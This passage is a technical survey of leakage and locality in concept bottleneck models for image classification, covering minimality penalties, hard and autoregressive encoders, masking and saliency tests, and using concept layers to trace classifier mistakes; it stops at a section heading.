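Write Z for the value in a unit, C for its true concept and X for the input. A unit is sufficient if it contains everything that the input reveals about the concept, so that I(Z;C) = I(X;C). It is minimal if, once the concept is known, its value reveals nothing more about the input, so that I(Z;X|C) = 0. Because the encoder computes Z from the input alone, the unit's total information about the input splits exactly into these two parts:

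I(Z;X) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C).

In the migration example, the bit about the beak belongs in the unit, and the bit about migration is the excess.

The concept loss affects only the first part, I(Z;C). Cross-entropy is an upper bound on H(C|Z), the uncertainty about the concept that remains when the unit's value is known, so lowering the loss tends to raise I(Z;C). The loss does not include the second part, I(Z;X|C), so a unit that also encodes the species, the background and the time of day can have the same concept loss as a unit that encodes only the beak.

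### Deriving a penalty for the excess

Almudévar and colleagues add the missing term in their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models. They cannot compute I(Z;X|C) directly for a large network, so they minimise an upper bound on it.

The encoder computes a value m(x) from the photograph, and the unit's output is that value plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The noise keeps the amount of information finite, since an exact real number could encode an unlimited amount. The output has one distribution for this photograph and another over all photographs with the same concept label. If the two are identical for every photograph, the photograph gives no further information about the output once the label is known. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the first distribution differs from the second, and its average over the dataset equals I(Z;X|C).

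The second distribution is a mixture over the whole dataset and has no simple formula. A prediction takes its place: a Gaussian, also of variance σ², centred on a value r(c) that depends only on the concept label. An error in this prediction can only increase the average divergence, so the result is never smaller than I(Z;X|C). For two Gaussians with the same variance, the divergence reduces to

(m(x) − r(c))² / 2σ².

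The penalty is therefore the squared distance between the value computed from the photograph and the value predicted from its concept label. A yes/no concept has only two predicted values, one for "present" and one for "absent".

For the migration unit, the best predictions are 0.15 for birds without hooked beaks and 0.85 for birds with them. All four outputs (0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9) are 0.05 away from their predictions. The penalty pulls 0.8 and 0.9 together at 0.85, where the label predictor can no longer distinguish which birds migrate. The bound can be loose, since with σ = 0.01 the penalty here is 18 bits and the true excess is 1 bit. But if the penalty reaches zero, the excess must be zero too.

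A weight γ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ = 0 gives an ordinary CBM. If the losses are measured in bits, encoding migration lowers the label loss by 1 but adds a penalty of γ, so this leak raises the total loss when γ is above 1. The information about the beak adds no penalty at any weight.

The predicted values are also useful for interventions. Koh and colleagues had to choose a percentile of past logits to represent "present". In a minimal unit, r(present) is the natural value to insert, because the label predictor was trained on outputs close to it.

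### Robot arms and natural photographs

Almudévar and colleagues tested the penalty on five datasets. MPI3D shows an object on a robot arm, and Shapes3D shows a solid in a coloured room. Both vary a few known factors, such as colour and size, so researchers can treat some factors as concepts and leave the rest unlabelled. The other three datasets, CIFAR-10, CUB (birds) and AwA2 (50 animal species with attribute labels), contain natural photographs. On each dataset, the researchers measured concept accuracy, label accuracy and how much information about unlabelled factors remained in the concept layer.

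On MPI3D, the leftover information fell from 28.1% to 0. On CIFAR-10, it fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

One likely reason for the contrast is that MPI3D contains every combination of its factors, so an object's colour does not help to predict its size. In natural photographs, concepts and unlabelled factors occur together. An animal with hooves probably has four legs, so even a perfectly minimal "hooves" unit helps to predict the number of legs. Some of the remaining 17.6% may come from such correlations, and a penalty on the excess should not remove that part.

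Compression is also limited when a photograph leaves it unclear whether a concept is present. The output with the smallest expected squared distance then lies between r(absent) and r(present), at a point that depends on the probability, so the penalty leaves graded outputs in place. Lockhart and colleagues' clusters showed that such gradations can reveal the label. In clean synthetic images, the encoder can be nearly certain of every concept, so this source of excess almost disappears.

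### Why accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%

Removing the excess from the MPI3D model was expensive. Label accuracy was 99.9% without the penalty and 24.9% at its strongest setting.

This fall in accuracy is expected when the concept set is incomplete. In the four-species example, a label predictor that receives only "hooked beak" and "black wing" must guess between crows and ravens, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%. A CBM that scores 99% on this task must be using other information. On MPI3D, the labelled concepts support an accuracy of only about 24%, and the comparison models that passed hard concept values to the label predictor also fell to about that level. So roughly three quarters of the original model's accuracy depended on information that its concepts did not contain.

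The penalty did not damage the model's reasoning with concepts, since those concepts alone could never have solved the task. This does not settle whether a developer should want the 24.9% model, and Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage when the concepts are insufficient for the task.

### Penalising all the information instead

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises the total information about the input, I(Z;X), rather than only the excess. Its objective rewards information about the concept and about the label, each with a weight of 1, and penalises information about the input with a weight of β.

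In the migration example, the beak bit adds 1 to the objective through the concept reward, and the migration bit adds 1 through the label reward. Each bit also incurs a penalty of β. A β below 1 keeps both bits and a β above 1 discards both, so no setting removes only the leak. Real training uses approximations of these quantities, so the example does not establish what happens in practice, but it shows why penalising the total is less selective.

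The experiments used β = 0.5, chosen after a comparison of six values was inconclusive. On CUB, the penalty raised a jointly trained soft model's species accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%. A network without concepts reached 91.9%. On aPY, a set of everyday objects and animals, one version of the penalty raised the same type of model's accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0%. On AwA2, most changes were under one percentage point, and several were decreases.

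These gains are hard to attribute to compression, because the researchers estimated that some ordinary CBMs retained less information about the input than the penalised versions. They argue that ordinary CBMs "over-compress" and lose useful features, while their own method first makes the concepts informative and then compresses selectively. That may be right, but the penalty probably helps in some other way, since it can leave a model with more of the information it is meant to reduce.

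### Passing on only yes or no

Hard concepts limit each unit to 1 bit without a penalty term in the training loss, but hard CBMs tend to predict labels less accurately than soft ones. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), attribute the gap to an incomplete concept set and an encoder that predicts each concept separately.

Suppose an animal is half hidden, and the encoder gives "fur" and "scales" a probability of 0.5 each. Drawing the two values separately gives both features a quarter of the time and neither feature another quarter. A soft label predictor receives the probabilities and can learn that a pair of 0.5s means "one or the other", but a hard one receives only the drawn values, which describe an impossible animal half the time.

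Their remedy is an autoregressive encoder, which predicts concepts in a fixed order and uses the earlier predictions as inputs for the later ones. Once it has sampled "fur" as present, it can give "scales" a probability near zero. To predict a label, the model samples 200 complete sets of concepts and averages the label predictor's outputs.

Interventions need an extra step because an expert may correct a concept that comes late in the order. The model keeps the corrected value fixed, samples the other concepts, and weights each sampled set by the probability that the encoder would have produced the corrected value given the earlier concepts in the order. Sets that make the correction implausible get little weight, so confirming "scales" lowers the probability of "fur", even if the model predicted fur first.

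The table gives some of Havasi and colleagues' results on CUB. The middle column uses a stricter measure than the usual concept accuracy because all 112 concepts must be right at once.

| Model | All concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

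The model with λ = 0.01 almost never got all the concepts right, yet it identified the species in 82.1% of photographs. The autoregressive model came within one percentage point of the best soft model's species accuracy. Correcting its concepts improved its predictions, whereas the jointly trained soft models got worse as experts corrected more concepts.

The gains in concept accuracy are less clear. The independent soft model and the hard model train their encoders on the same objective, so leakage cannot explain the 20-point difference between them. The hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60, which probably explains much of the difference. Both scored 38.7% on hospital records, where each trained for 20 passes. For birds, the soft models also used a linear layer as the label predictor, while the hard models used a two-layer network. Parisini and colleagues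 later found that an overly simple label predictor increases leakage, so this put the soft models at a disadvantage.

The choice of labels also explains why the autoregressive model's two accuracies, 81.4% and 81.7%, are almost equal. Havasi and colleagues used the majority-voted labels, in which the species determines all 112 concepts. Once the first few predictions have narrowed the photograph down to one species, the encoder can predict the remaining concepts from the species alone. A model that recognises frigatebirds and then outputs the attributes it has learned for them would get the same scores as one that examines the beak, wings and belly in turn.

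The hospital task is a useful check because patients, unlike birds, are not divided into species. The model predicts an early warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts such as "severe fever", with data from 17,289 patients. The autoregressive encoder got all the concepts right in 41.0% of cases, against 38.7% for the ordinary hard model, and raised label accuracy from 46.6% to 48.5%, slightly above the best soft model. These improvements are much smaller than those on birds.

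Training takes about seven times as long on the hospital data and five times as long on the bird data. According to Makonnen and colleagues, stochastic CBMs avoid the slow chain by learning one joint distribution over all the concepts.

A hard CBM stayed at chance in Park's shuffling test, but hard values do not guarantee that each unit encodes only its concept. A hundred yes/no units can carry up to 100 bits, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that irrelevant concepts can still pass unintended information to the label predictor.

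### Measuring what the concepts leave out

An autoregressive encoder does nothing for the other cause of the accuracy gap, missing concepts. For that, Havasi and colleagues add a side-channel of unnamed yes/no units, 100 of them for birds. They also define a completeness score that indicates in advance how much accuracy strict compression is likely to cost:

completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X).

The numerator is the information about the label from the true concepts alone, and the denominator is the information from the concepts and the input together. In the four-species example, if the photograph identifies the species, the score is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the input adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide.

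Havasi and colleagues estimate the score by comparing predictions that use the side-channel with predictions that replace its values with a guess from the named concepts. A user can make the same replacement to switch the side-channel off when the named concepts must account for the whole prediction. When they withheld some concepts from training, the side-channel raised the hard model's accuracy to that of the soft joint model, which suggests that it captured roughly the information the soft model had been leaking.

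Interventions on the named concepts stayed about as effective as in a model trained on the full list, except when an expert corrected only one or two groups of bird concepts. In other experiments, unnamed units made interventions much weaker, so this result may depend on the side-channel's design or on the data.

### Penalising only information about the label

A leak matters most when it helps to predict the label, and Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) penalise only that kind in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model classifies news articles from a photograph and a short text. The penalty is the CTL score in a form that training can minimise:

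[(I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)) / H(Y)]².

Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the unit's output, but estimates that sort outputs into bins change in jumps. Moreau and colleagues instead put a small Gaussian bump around each example's output and add up the bumps to estimate how common each value is, overall and within each class. Squaring the difference, instead of setting negative values to zero, also penalises a unit that carries too little information about the label. The penalty starts at zero and grows during training so that the units can learn their concepts first.

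On articles about sports, music, food and technology, the penalty reduced average leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%. Early in training, the typical output of the unit for "athletic performance" differed between food, music and technology articles, although none of these has much to do with athletics. By the end, the output distributions for these three topics had nearly merged, while the distribution for sports articles remained distinct.

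The model also replaces the linear label predictor with one that learns a separate curve for each combination of concept and class. Each concept's contribution to the score can still be read separately, but it can now level off or bend. This change alone reduced leakage from 0.208 to 0.145.

The interventions are better evidence than the score, because a model trained to lower a score will usually do well on it. Replacing predicted concepts with their reference values steadily improved this model. An independently trained CBM improved at first and then declined slightly, and a model that had used a side-channel during training got worse.

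Moreau and colleagues say that their method has the least leakage on every dataset, but their figures for birds don't fully support this. With the larger of two image-and-text networks, their model leaked 0.045 on 15 CUB species, compared with 0.025 for the independent CBM, although theirs was far more accurate (85.3% against 72.3%). The bird task was also unusual because the researchers wrote each photograph's text description from its concept labels, so the input stated many of the concepts in words.

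This penalty covers less than the one from Almudévar and colleagues. It allows a unit to encode a photograph's background as long as this reveals nothing about the label. Because it scores each unit separately, two units could also jointly reveal information about the label that neither reveals alone.

### Limiting which concepts feed which labels

Another approach leaves the units as they are but restricts their connections. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have an expert specify which concepts may influence each other and which labels each concept may influence, then build the network with only those links. In a clothing classifier, for example, "has sleeves" might feed the scores for shirts and coats but not for boots, so the sleeve unit cannot raise the score for boots, whatever else it encodes.

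On a version of Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) with an incomplete concept list, the restrictions reduced leakage from 30 percentage points to 0. As on MPI3D, removing the leak lowered accuracy to roughly what the concepts could support, in this case about 57%, close to the limit of 60%. Kalampalikis and colleagues also offer an optional side-channel to recover some of the lost accuracy, with a penalty that keeps the model from relying on it too heavily.

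The method depends on knowing the correct links beforehand. That is a reasonable requirement for sleeves and coats, but much harder to meet for a disease whose signs doctors still dispute. The sleeve unit could also encode extra information that distinguishes shirts from coats, because the expert has allowed it to feed both.

### What a minimal unit says about location

If every unit in a layer were minimal, it would be clear what an intervention changes. The "black wing" unit could carry information about the beak only to the extent that black wings and hooked beaks occur together. Overwriting the "hooked beak" unit would then replace all the information about the beak that the label predictor receives, except what the other true concepts imply. Each concept would be localised in the strict sense, and the MPI3D result shows that training can come close to this when the factors are independent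 and the labels are exact.

The guarantee is relative to the concept labels, because the penalty measures distance from a value predicted from the label. If workers disagree about a belly's colour, the penalty pulls the unit towards whichever answer the dataset contains. The majority-voted CUB labels also count a frigatebird's beak as hooked when it is out of view. To bring the penalty to zero, the encoder must output the same value whether or not the beak is visible, which it can do only by recognising the species from the rest of the bird. A unit can therefore be perfectly minimal under these labels and still detect the species rather than the beak's shape.

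Compression needs a label for every concept from which it is meant to remove excess information, and it does not prevent reasoning shortcuts, in which a model predicts task labels correctly from concepts with unintended meanings. It also does not restrict which pixels the encoder uses. If hooked beaks and water always occur together in the training photographs, a "hooked beak" unit that detects water has no excess information to remove.

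## Does a concept unit respond to the right part of the input?

A unit is named "leg colour" because developers assigned it that concept. The concept loss rewards correct predictions regardless of which pixels they came from, so the unit could predict black legs from the legs, the shape of the head or the water behind the bird.

On CUB, very high concept accuracy can be a sign that a model isn't using the part of the image a concept describes. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the majority-voted labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found that they agreed on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Koh and colleagues' models matched the voted labels about 97% of the time. Annotators' mistakes explain part of the gap, since voting removes many of them. But when a bird's leg is hidden, an encoder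 can match the leg's voted colour only by using something else.

### Saliency maps of wings and legs

A saliency map marks each pixel of a picture by its estimated influence on one output. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for bird concepts using three methods. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the photograph. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as a baseline image, in this case random noise, gradually changes into the photograph.

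"Wing pattern" has separate units for solid, spotted and striped wings, so the researchers averaged the maps for these units. The averaged map covered the entire bird in both the joint and the independent model. For "leg colour", none of the three methods highlighted the leg. Both models had predicted the concepts correctly in these photographs. The independent model's encoder is not trained on the label loss, so joint training can't be the only cause of the poor localisation.

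This evidence consists of a few example pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing saliency methods may be unsuited to concept bottlenecks. Later measurements support the warning. Alshami and colleagues measured what share of a concept's saliency falls inside the region that people had marked for it. For an ordinary CBM on CUB, the share was 28% with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network. It was 65% with Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens that map using pixel-level gradients, and 22% with a third method. On Pascal-Part, a dataset with many small object parts, the share was between 5% and 8% for all three methods, although concept accuracy was 96%. Small parts are harder to match, but the maps spread far beyond them.

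### Changing the picture and watching the score

A more direct test is to alter part of the picture and see whether the concept score changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region, Lⱼ(x), as the smallest set of input features that is enough to determine concept j in input x. Changes outside this region should not affect the score. For "hooked beak", the region is the pixels that show the beak. For some concepts, such as "blurry photograph", it is the whole picture, so every encoder trivially respects locality because nothing lies outside the region.

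The three tests differ in which changes to the input x they allow. The encoder gives each concept j a score gⱼ(x) between 0 and 1. Each test measures how much this score changes and averages the result over the concepts.

The adversarial test looks for the most damaging change outside the region:

max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, over all x′ that are identical to x inside Lⱼ(x).

An algorithm repeatedly changes the permitted pixels in whichever direction moves the score most. Raman and colleagues call the result "locality leakage", although it measures sensitivity to pixels rather than extra information in a concept unit.

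The altered pictures may look like nothing in the dataset, so the in-distribution test uses only real examples:

max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, over all x′ in the dataset with the same true value of concept j.

One test checks whether two birds with hooked beaks get similar "hooked beak" scores, however much the birds differ otherwise. The test doesn't hold the beak's pixels fixed, so it can miss a unit that responds to the wrong part of the image. If hooked beaks always appear with water in the dataset, a unit that detects water perfectly gets the ideal test result of zero.

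The masking test covers part of the picture. Let M(x, j) be the picture with concept j's region blacked out. The two quantities to compare are

relevant masking: |gⱼ(M(x, j)) − gⱼ(x)|

irrelevant masking: |gⱼ(M(x, i)) − gⱼ(x)|, averaged over concepts i whose regions do not overlap with j's.

Hiding the beak should change the "hooked beak" score, and hiding the tail should not.

### Triangles, birds and household objects

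Raman and colleagues first used artificial pictures with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The concepts record which shape is at each position. The shapes are independent, so looking at one position doesn't help the encoder predict the shape at another.

Even so, every convolutional encoder failed the adversarial test. Changes outside the region moved the average score by at least 0.4, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks, all of which had perfect concept accuracy. Deeper convolutional encoders still did worse when the researchers held constant either the number of parameters or the size of the image area that each final feature can draw on. However, deeper fully connected networks did not generally do worse, so the advice to use shallow encoders may not apply to them.

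For real photographs, they used CUB and ten object types from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The table shows their results for several kinds of CBM, including a probabilistic one that represents each concept as a distribution over vectors.

| Data | Model | Adversarial | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Ordinary CBM | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.72 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
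| Shapes | Probabilistic CBM | 0.64 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Birds | Ordinary CBM | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | – | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | Concept embedding model | – | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | Probabilistic CBM | – | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Ordinary CBM | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding model | – | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic CBM | – | 0.024 | 0.008 |

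The results in the first row depend heavily on the test. On the shapes, the ordinary CBM had the worst possible adversarial score, 1.00, but it did very well under masking. Hiding a shape moved its own concepts by 0.5, which is about ideal because one of the two concepts at each position was already false. Hiding a different shape barely changed them. Most neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial changes, so the 1.00 shows that pixels elsewhere can change a concept's score, but not that the score depends on them in normal use.

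Every model did badly on the masking tests with birds. Most bird concepts are absent from any one photograph, so hiding the right part would often change little, and even a perfectly local encoder might score low for relevant masking. But its score for irrelevant masking should be close to 0. The ordinary CBM scored 0.113 and 0.107 on the two measures, so hiding the wrong part changed a concept about as much as hiding the right one. Alshami and colleagues object that masks introduce artefacts, and a large black patch could well disturb an encoder in general. But Raman and colleagues found the same pattern when they filled the patches with average colours.

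Covering the tail in one photograph did not change the prediction for tail colour. Across the dataset, even large masks over the tail did little to change confident predictions about its colour and shape. Raman and colleagues suggest that the training data encourage this, because some photographs hide the tail but still have a label for its colour.

### Can context be legitimate evidence?

A birdwatcher who sees a frigatebird with its head behind a branch can still tell that its beak is hooked, because the rest of the bird identifies the species. By this argument, an encoder that uses correlated context is using good evidence, and requiring it to detect each concept from the matching part of the image would only make it less accurate.

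Raman and colleagues accept that such an encoder may be accurate but argue that its concept scores are no longer reliable explanations. A CBM's "hooked beak" score is supposed to help explain why it predicted "frigatebird". If the encoder inferred the hooked beak from other signs of a frigatebird, that explanation is circular. The score is also likely to fail when the usual context changes.

The circularity also affects corrections. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a label predictor trained on such scores learns to treat "hooked beak" as evidence about the whole bird. Someone who inspects the beak and overwrites the score supplies evidence about the beak alone, so the correction's effect on the label no longer reflects what they saw. The birdwatcher's inference is therefore reasonable if the only aim is to fill in a missing attribute, but a poor basis for an explanation that people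 are meant to check.

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) built *SUB*, a dataset of 38,400 synthetic bird images, to test how models respond to misleading context. They used an image generator to change one attribute of a familiar species and keep the rest, for example giving a blue jay a yellow crown. They discarded images in which the change had failed, and people who checked the remaining images identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time.

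An independently trained CBM was 95.9% accurate on the same kinds of attributes in ordinary CUB photographs. On the altered birds, it detected the new attribute in only 40.8% of cases and still predicted the old one in 48.4%. For the blue jay with a yellow crown, it predicted exactly the concepts of a normal blue jay. A concept embedding model had the best detection rate, 45.7%.

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every CBM detected the new attribute less often than chance (50%). That comparison is a little harsh, because most concepts are usually absent, and a unit biased towards predicting absence will often miss a concept that is present. But this bias cannot explain why the independent model kept predicting attributes that were no longer in the image. Generated images may cause errors for other reasons, but these errors are what one would expect if the encoder inferred concepts from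 the species.

### What the training data allow

Raman and colleagues prove a theorem about when an encoder can predict a concept without using its region. Suppose it already knows some other concepts perfectly. A "clue" is a rule such as "if the wing is black, the beak is hooked". There are s clues, each applies to at least a fraction β of examples, and each is wrong at most a fraction α of the time when it applies. The encoder goes through the clues in order, uses the first that applies, and answers "absent" if none does. Its error is then at most

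α + (1 − β)^s.

The first term covers wrong clues, and the second covers examples to which no clue applies. With five clues that each apply to half the examples and are wrong 5% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8%. So an encoder could predict hooked beaks with about 92% accuracy without using the beak. The proof multiplies the probabilities that each clue fails to apply, which is valid only if the clues apply independently, a condition missing from the theorem. If all five clues always appear together, they cover no more examples than one clue does. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it.

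If correlations between concepts make this possible, more varied data should help. Raman and colleagues trained encoders on different fractions of the available concept combinations. With half the combinations, the in-distribution score fell to 0.06 on the eight-shape pictures and to 0.14 on birds and COCO.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, attribute the earlier failures largely to CUB's labels. They trained ordinary CBMs on pictures of three playing cards, with one concept for each of the 52 cards and a label for the type of poker hand. For most concepts, between 70% and 80% of the positive saliency fell on the correct card. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give.

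They then limited the dataset to six fixed hands, so that each label always had the same concepts, as in the majority-voted CUB. Most units no longer picked out their own card. The two and the four of hearts, for instance, appeared only together, so the encoder could not learn from the training data which was which.

The evidence from real images is weaker. On chest X-rays, at most about 40% of a concept's saliency fell inside the areas radiologists outlined. Using labels specific to each X-ray instead of fixed labels improved results for some findings and worsened them for others. Bader and colleagues also trained CBMs on CUB's original per-photograph labels, but these models were no better at detecting substituted attributes. However, those labels are noisy, and the species still determines most of the attribute combinations in the encoder's training images.

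Raman and colleagues' best-supported recommendation is to use varied data. They also suggest smaller encoders, and concept embedding models or probabilistic CBMs, which had lower adversarial scores on the shapes. In the masking tests on the shapes, however, both of these models reacted almost as strongly to hiding the wrong shape as to hiding the right one, which is evidence against preferring them. Neither weight decay, which penalises large weights, nor training on adversarial examples brought the adversarial score below 0.6 without reducing accuracy. Stopping training early did not solve the problem either.

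### Locality and leakage can fail separately

A unit can have little leakage, which concerns what its value reveals, and still have poor locality, meaning that its value depends on the wrong pixels. Alshami and colleagues tested hard CBMs, whose concept units output only yes or no. These models had almost no leakage by the CTL score, but on PartImageNet, another dataset with marked object parts, only about 16% of their saliency fell inside the right region.

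A "hooked beak" unit could depend only on the beak's pixels but output 0.8 for short hooked beaks and 0.9 for long ones. If beak length helps to identify the species, the unit leaks label information even though it satisfies locality. Locality also differs from localisation, which concerns whether an intervention changes all the information about a concept that the label depends on.

### Training a unit to use the right region

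*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a small layer to turn the features that a pretrained network computes at each image position into one map per concept. The model also compares a summary of the whole image with each concept. A cross-attention step, which learns how to weight one set of features using another, combines the maps and comparisons into concept scores. The training loss penalises wrong labels, wrong concepts and dense maps, but it never uses the true image regions of the concepts.

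On RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 images with 18 outlined attributes, SL-CBM raised concept accuracy to 90.2%, from 85.7% for the best earlier model in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues say it also beat the other methods on locality, but their figures are mixed. On the usual overlap measure, which divides the area shared by the map and the true region by the total area they cover, SL-CBM scored 16.2%, slightly below the earlier model's 17.1%. It scored higher, 44.6% to 39.3%, on a new measure that divides the shared area by the area of the map alone, so a small map can score well even if it misses most of the region.

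On CUB, replacing predicted concepts with true ones improved SL-CBM and harmed both comparison models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to SL-CBM's better locality, but it also predicted the concepts much more accurately (83.7%, against 69.4% and 59.2%), so concept accuracy could explain some or all of the difference. They acknowledge that the method depends on a good list of concepts, and it performed worse when it favored sparse maps too strongly. Its maps do make failures easier to notice, as in one example where the map for "tail" missed the tail.

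A later comparison by Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, was less favourable to SL-CBM. They found the most salient point for each concept and checked whether a window around it touched the correct region. On CUB, it did in 24.3% of cases for SL-CBM and 56.2% for an ordinary sequential CBM. SL-CBM also did worse than every model in the "concept-supervised" group on five of six datasets. The comparison used Grad-CAM instead of SL-CBM's own maps, which may have put SL-CBM at a disadvantage. But even a well-placed map would not prove that a concept score depends on that region, because the whole-image summary also affects SL-CBM's concept scores.

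The paper's own model, EA-CBM, makes each concept score the average of that concept's map and trains the maps on marked regions. Its success rate on CUB was 98.4%, and it beat every other model on all six datasets even with concept labels and marked regions for only 5% of the training images. Training also hides parts of the image, and an added loss term rewards the model when hiding the correct part lowers the score most. Without this term, the maps were almost as well placed, but hiding the correct region lowered the scores much less. Features at one position in these networks can contain information from the rest of the image, so a map can peak on the beak while the score depends partly on the background.

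Saralajew and colleagues ruled out that possibility by computing each concept score from a single small patch of the photograph. A separate classifier's accuracy at predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% obtained from the true per-photograph annotations. Much of the apparent value of the concept scores had therefore come from combining evidence across the photograph. But the encoder could still use any patch, and with majority-voted labels it often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail.

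## Can the concept layer reveal what makes an interpretation wrong?

A person looking at a picture can often see that a concept score is wrong, even if the score comes from the wrong part of the picture. This makes a concept layer useful for tracing mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues report, for example, that their label-free ImageNet model classified a photograph of a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a kind of hat.

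### Tracing one mistake

The label predictor is linear, and the researchers had scaled every unit to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images. For the strainer, the "a hat" unit had a value of 2.70, far above average. When they set it to 0, the prediction changed to "strainer". The weight from "a hat" to "poke bonnet" was reasonable, but the concept score was wrong. The intervention does not explain why the encoder gave the strainer a high "a hat" score.

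In other images, the active concepts look right and the answer is still wrong, which suggests that the weights are at fault. To change a prediction from "cricket" to "grasshopper", Oikarinen and colleagues chose the concept "a green color", raised its weight for "grasshopper" and lowered its weight for "cricket" by the same amount. Five such edits changed 10 of the 4.5 million weights. On the validation images, they corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy on the ten affected classes by 4.2 percentage points. This gain probably overstates how well such edits usually work, because the researchers report only edits that helped.

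The third possibility is a missing concept. Two species of snake may differ only in a fine pattern that nobody has put into words, and then the concept layer has no unit to correct. (Some apparent mistakes are none of these, because the image's own label is wrong or ambiguous.)

These cases suggest checking the encoder first, by correcting every concept score that disagrees with the picture and rerunning the label predictor. If the answer becomes right, the error came from the encoder. If it stays wrong, the next step is to look for images that have the same true concept values but a different label, like the crows and ravens in the four-species example. If there are any, the concept list is incomplete, and no choice of weights can get both labels right. If there are none, the error came from the label predictor. Leakage can make the first check unreliable, because overwriting a score also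 removes any extra information the unit held.

People can check the weights for problems before the model makes a mistake. In the ImageNet model, "citrus fruit" has a large weight for both "orange" and "lemon", and the colour concepts separate the two, as one would hope. A large weight from "beach" to a species of bird would be a warning, even if the model had classified every photograph correctly so far.

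### Finding mistakes that belong together

The strainer is a single example, so it doesn't show whether the "hat" unit fails regularly. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) searches for groups of mistakes with a common cause. For each misclassified validation image, the method estimates how much the prediction would change if each concept were set to present or absent. It keeps the most influential concepts for each class and clusters the images by their scores on those concepts. It then describes each cluster by the concepts that most strongly determine which images belong to it.

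One test uses pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and the label is their sum. In one cluster, the model had read the right-hand 3 as a 2, so it answered 5 instead of 6. The "2" unit was high and the "3" unit was low, which indicates a consistent confusion between the digits. In another cluster, made up of pairs of 1s, the model got every important concept right but the sum wrong. The researchers had coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red, so the label predictor had seen few examples without the colour. The first error calls for more varied 3s to train the encoder, and the second for more uncoloured pairs of 1s to train the label predictor.

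Another experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. In one cluster, the model classified landbirds as waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" were waterbirds. The background alone did not explain these errors, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly.

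Konforti and colleagues compared their clusters with the groups in which they knew the models would fail. For a jointly trained CBM on Waterbirds, 83% of the ten most typical images in the matching clusters came from the right group, against 62% for the best competing method. But the concept lists already included the factors that misled the models, because the researchers had added the backgrounds to the list for Waterbirds and "red" to the list for digits. They acknowledge that the method may work less well with noisy or incomplete concepts.

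### When the background has no unit

Koh and colleagues tested what happens when a misleading background is missing from the concept list. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto pictures of places. During training, each species had its own type of place, so every black-billed cuckoo appeared on a forest path. For the test, they reassigned the places, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops instead.

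| Model | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 62.7% | – |
| Joint CBM | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 48.2% | 7.2% |

All the models did badly, but the CBMs did better than the standard network, despite being slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues' explanation is that many species have black wings, so the encoder was trained on black wings against many backgrounds and no single background predicts them well, whereas each species always had the same background. The advantage therefore depends on concepts that many classes share. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

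The backgrounds still affected the concept units. Concept error was about twice the 3% measured on ordinary photographs. Someone reading the concept layer for an image of a cuckoo in a coffee shop would see only bird attributes, some of them wrong. They could correct the errors one by one, but the layer wouldn't show that the background caused them, because no unit is named after a forest path or a coffee shop.

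### Why deleting a concept may not remove its influence

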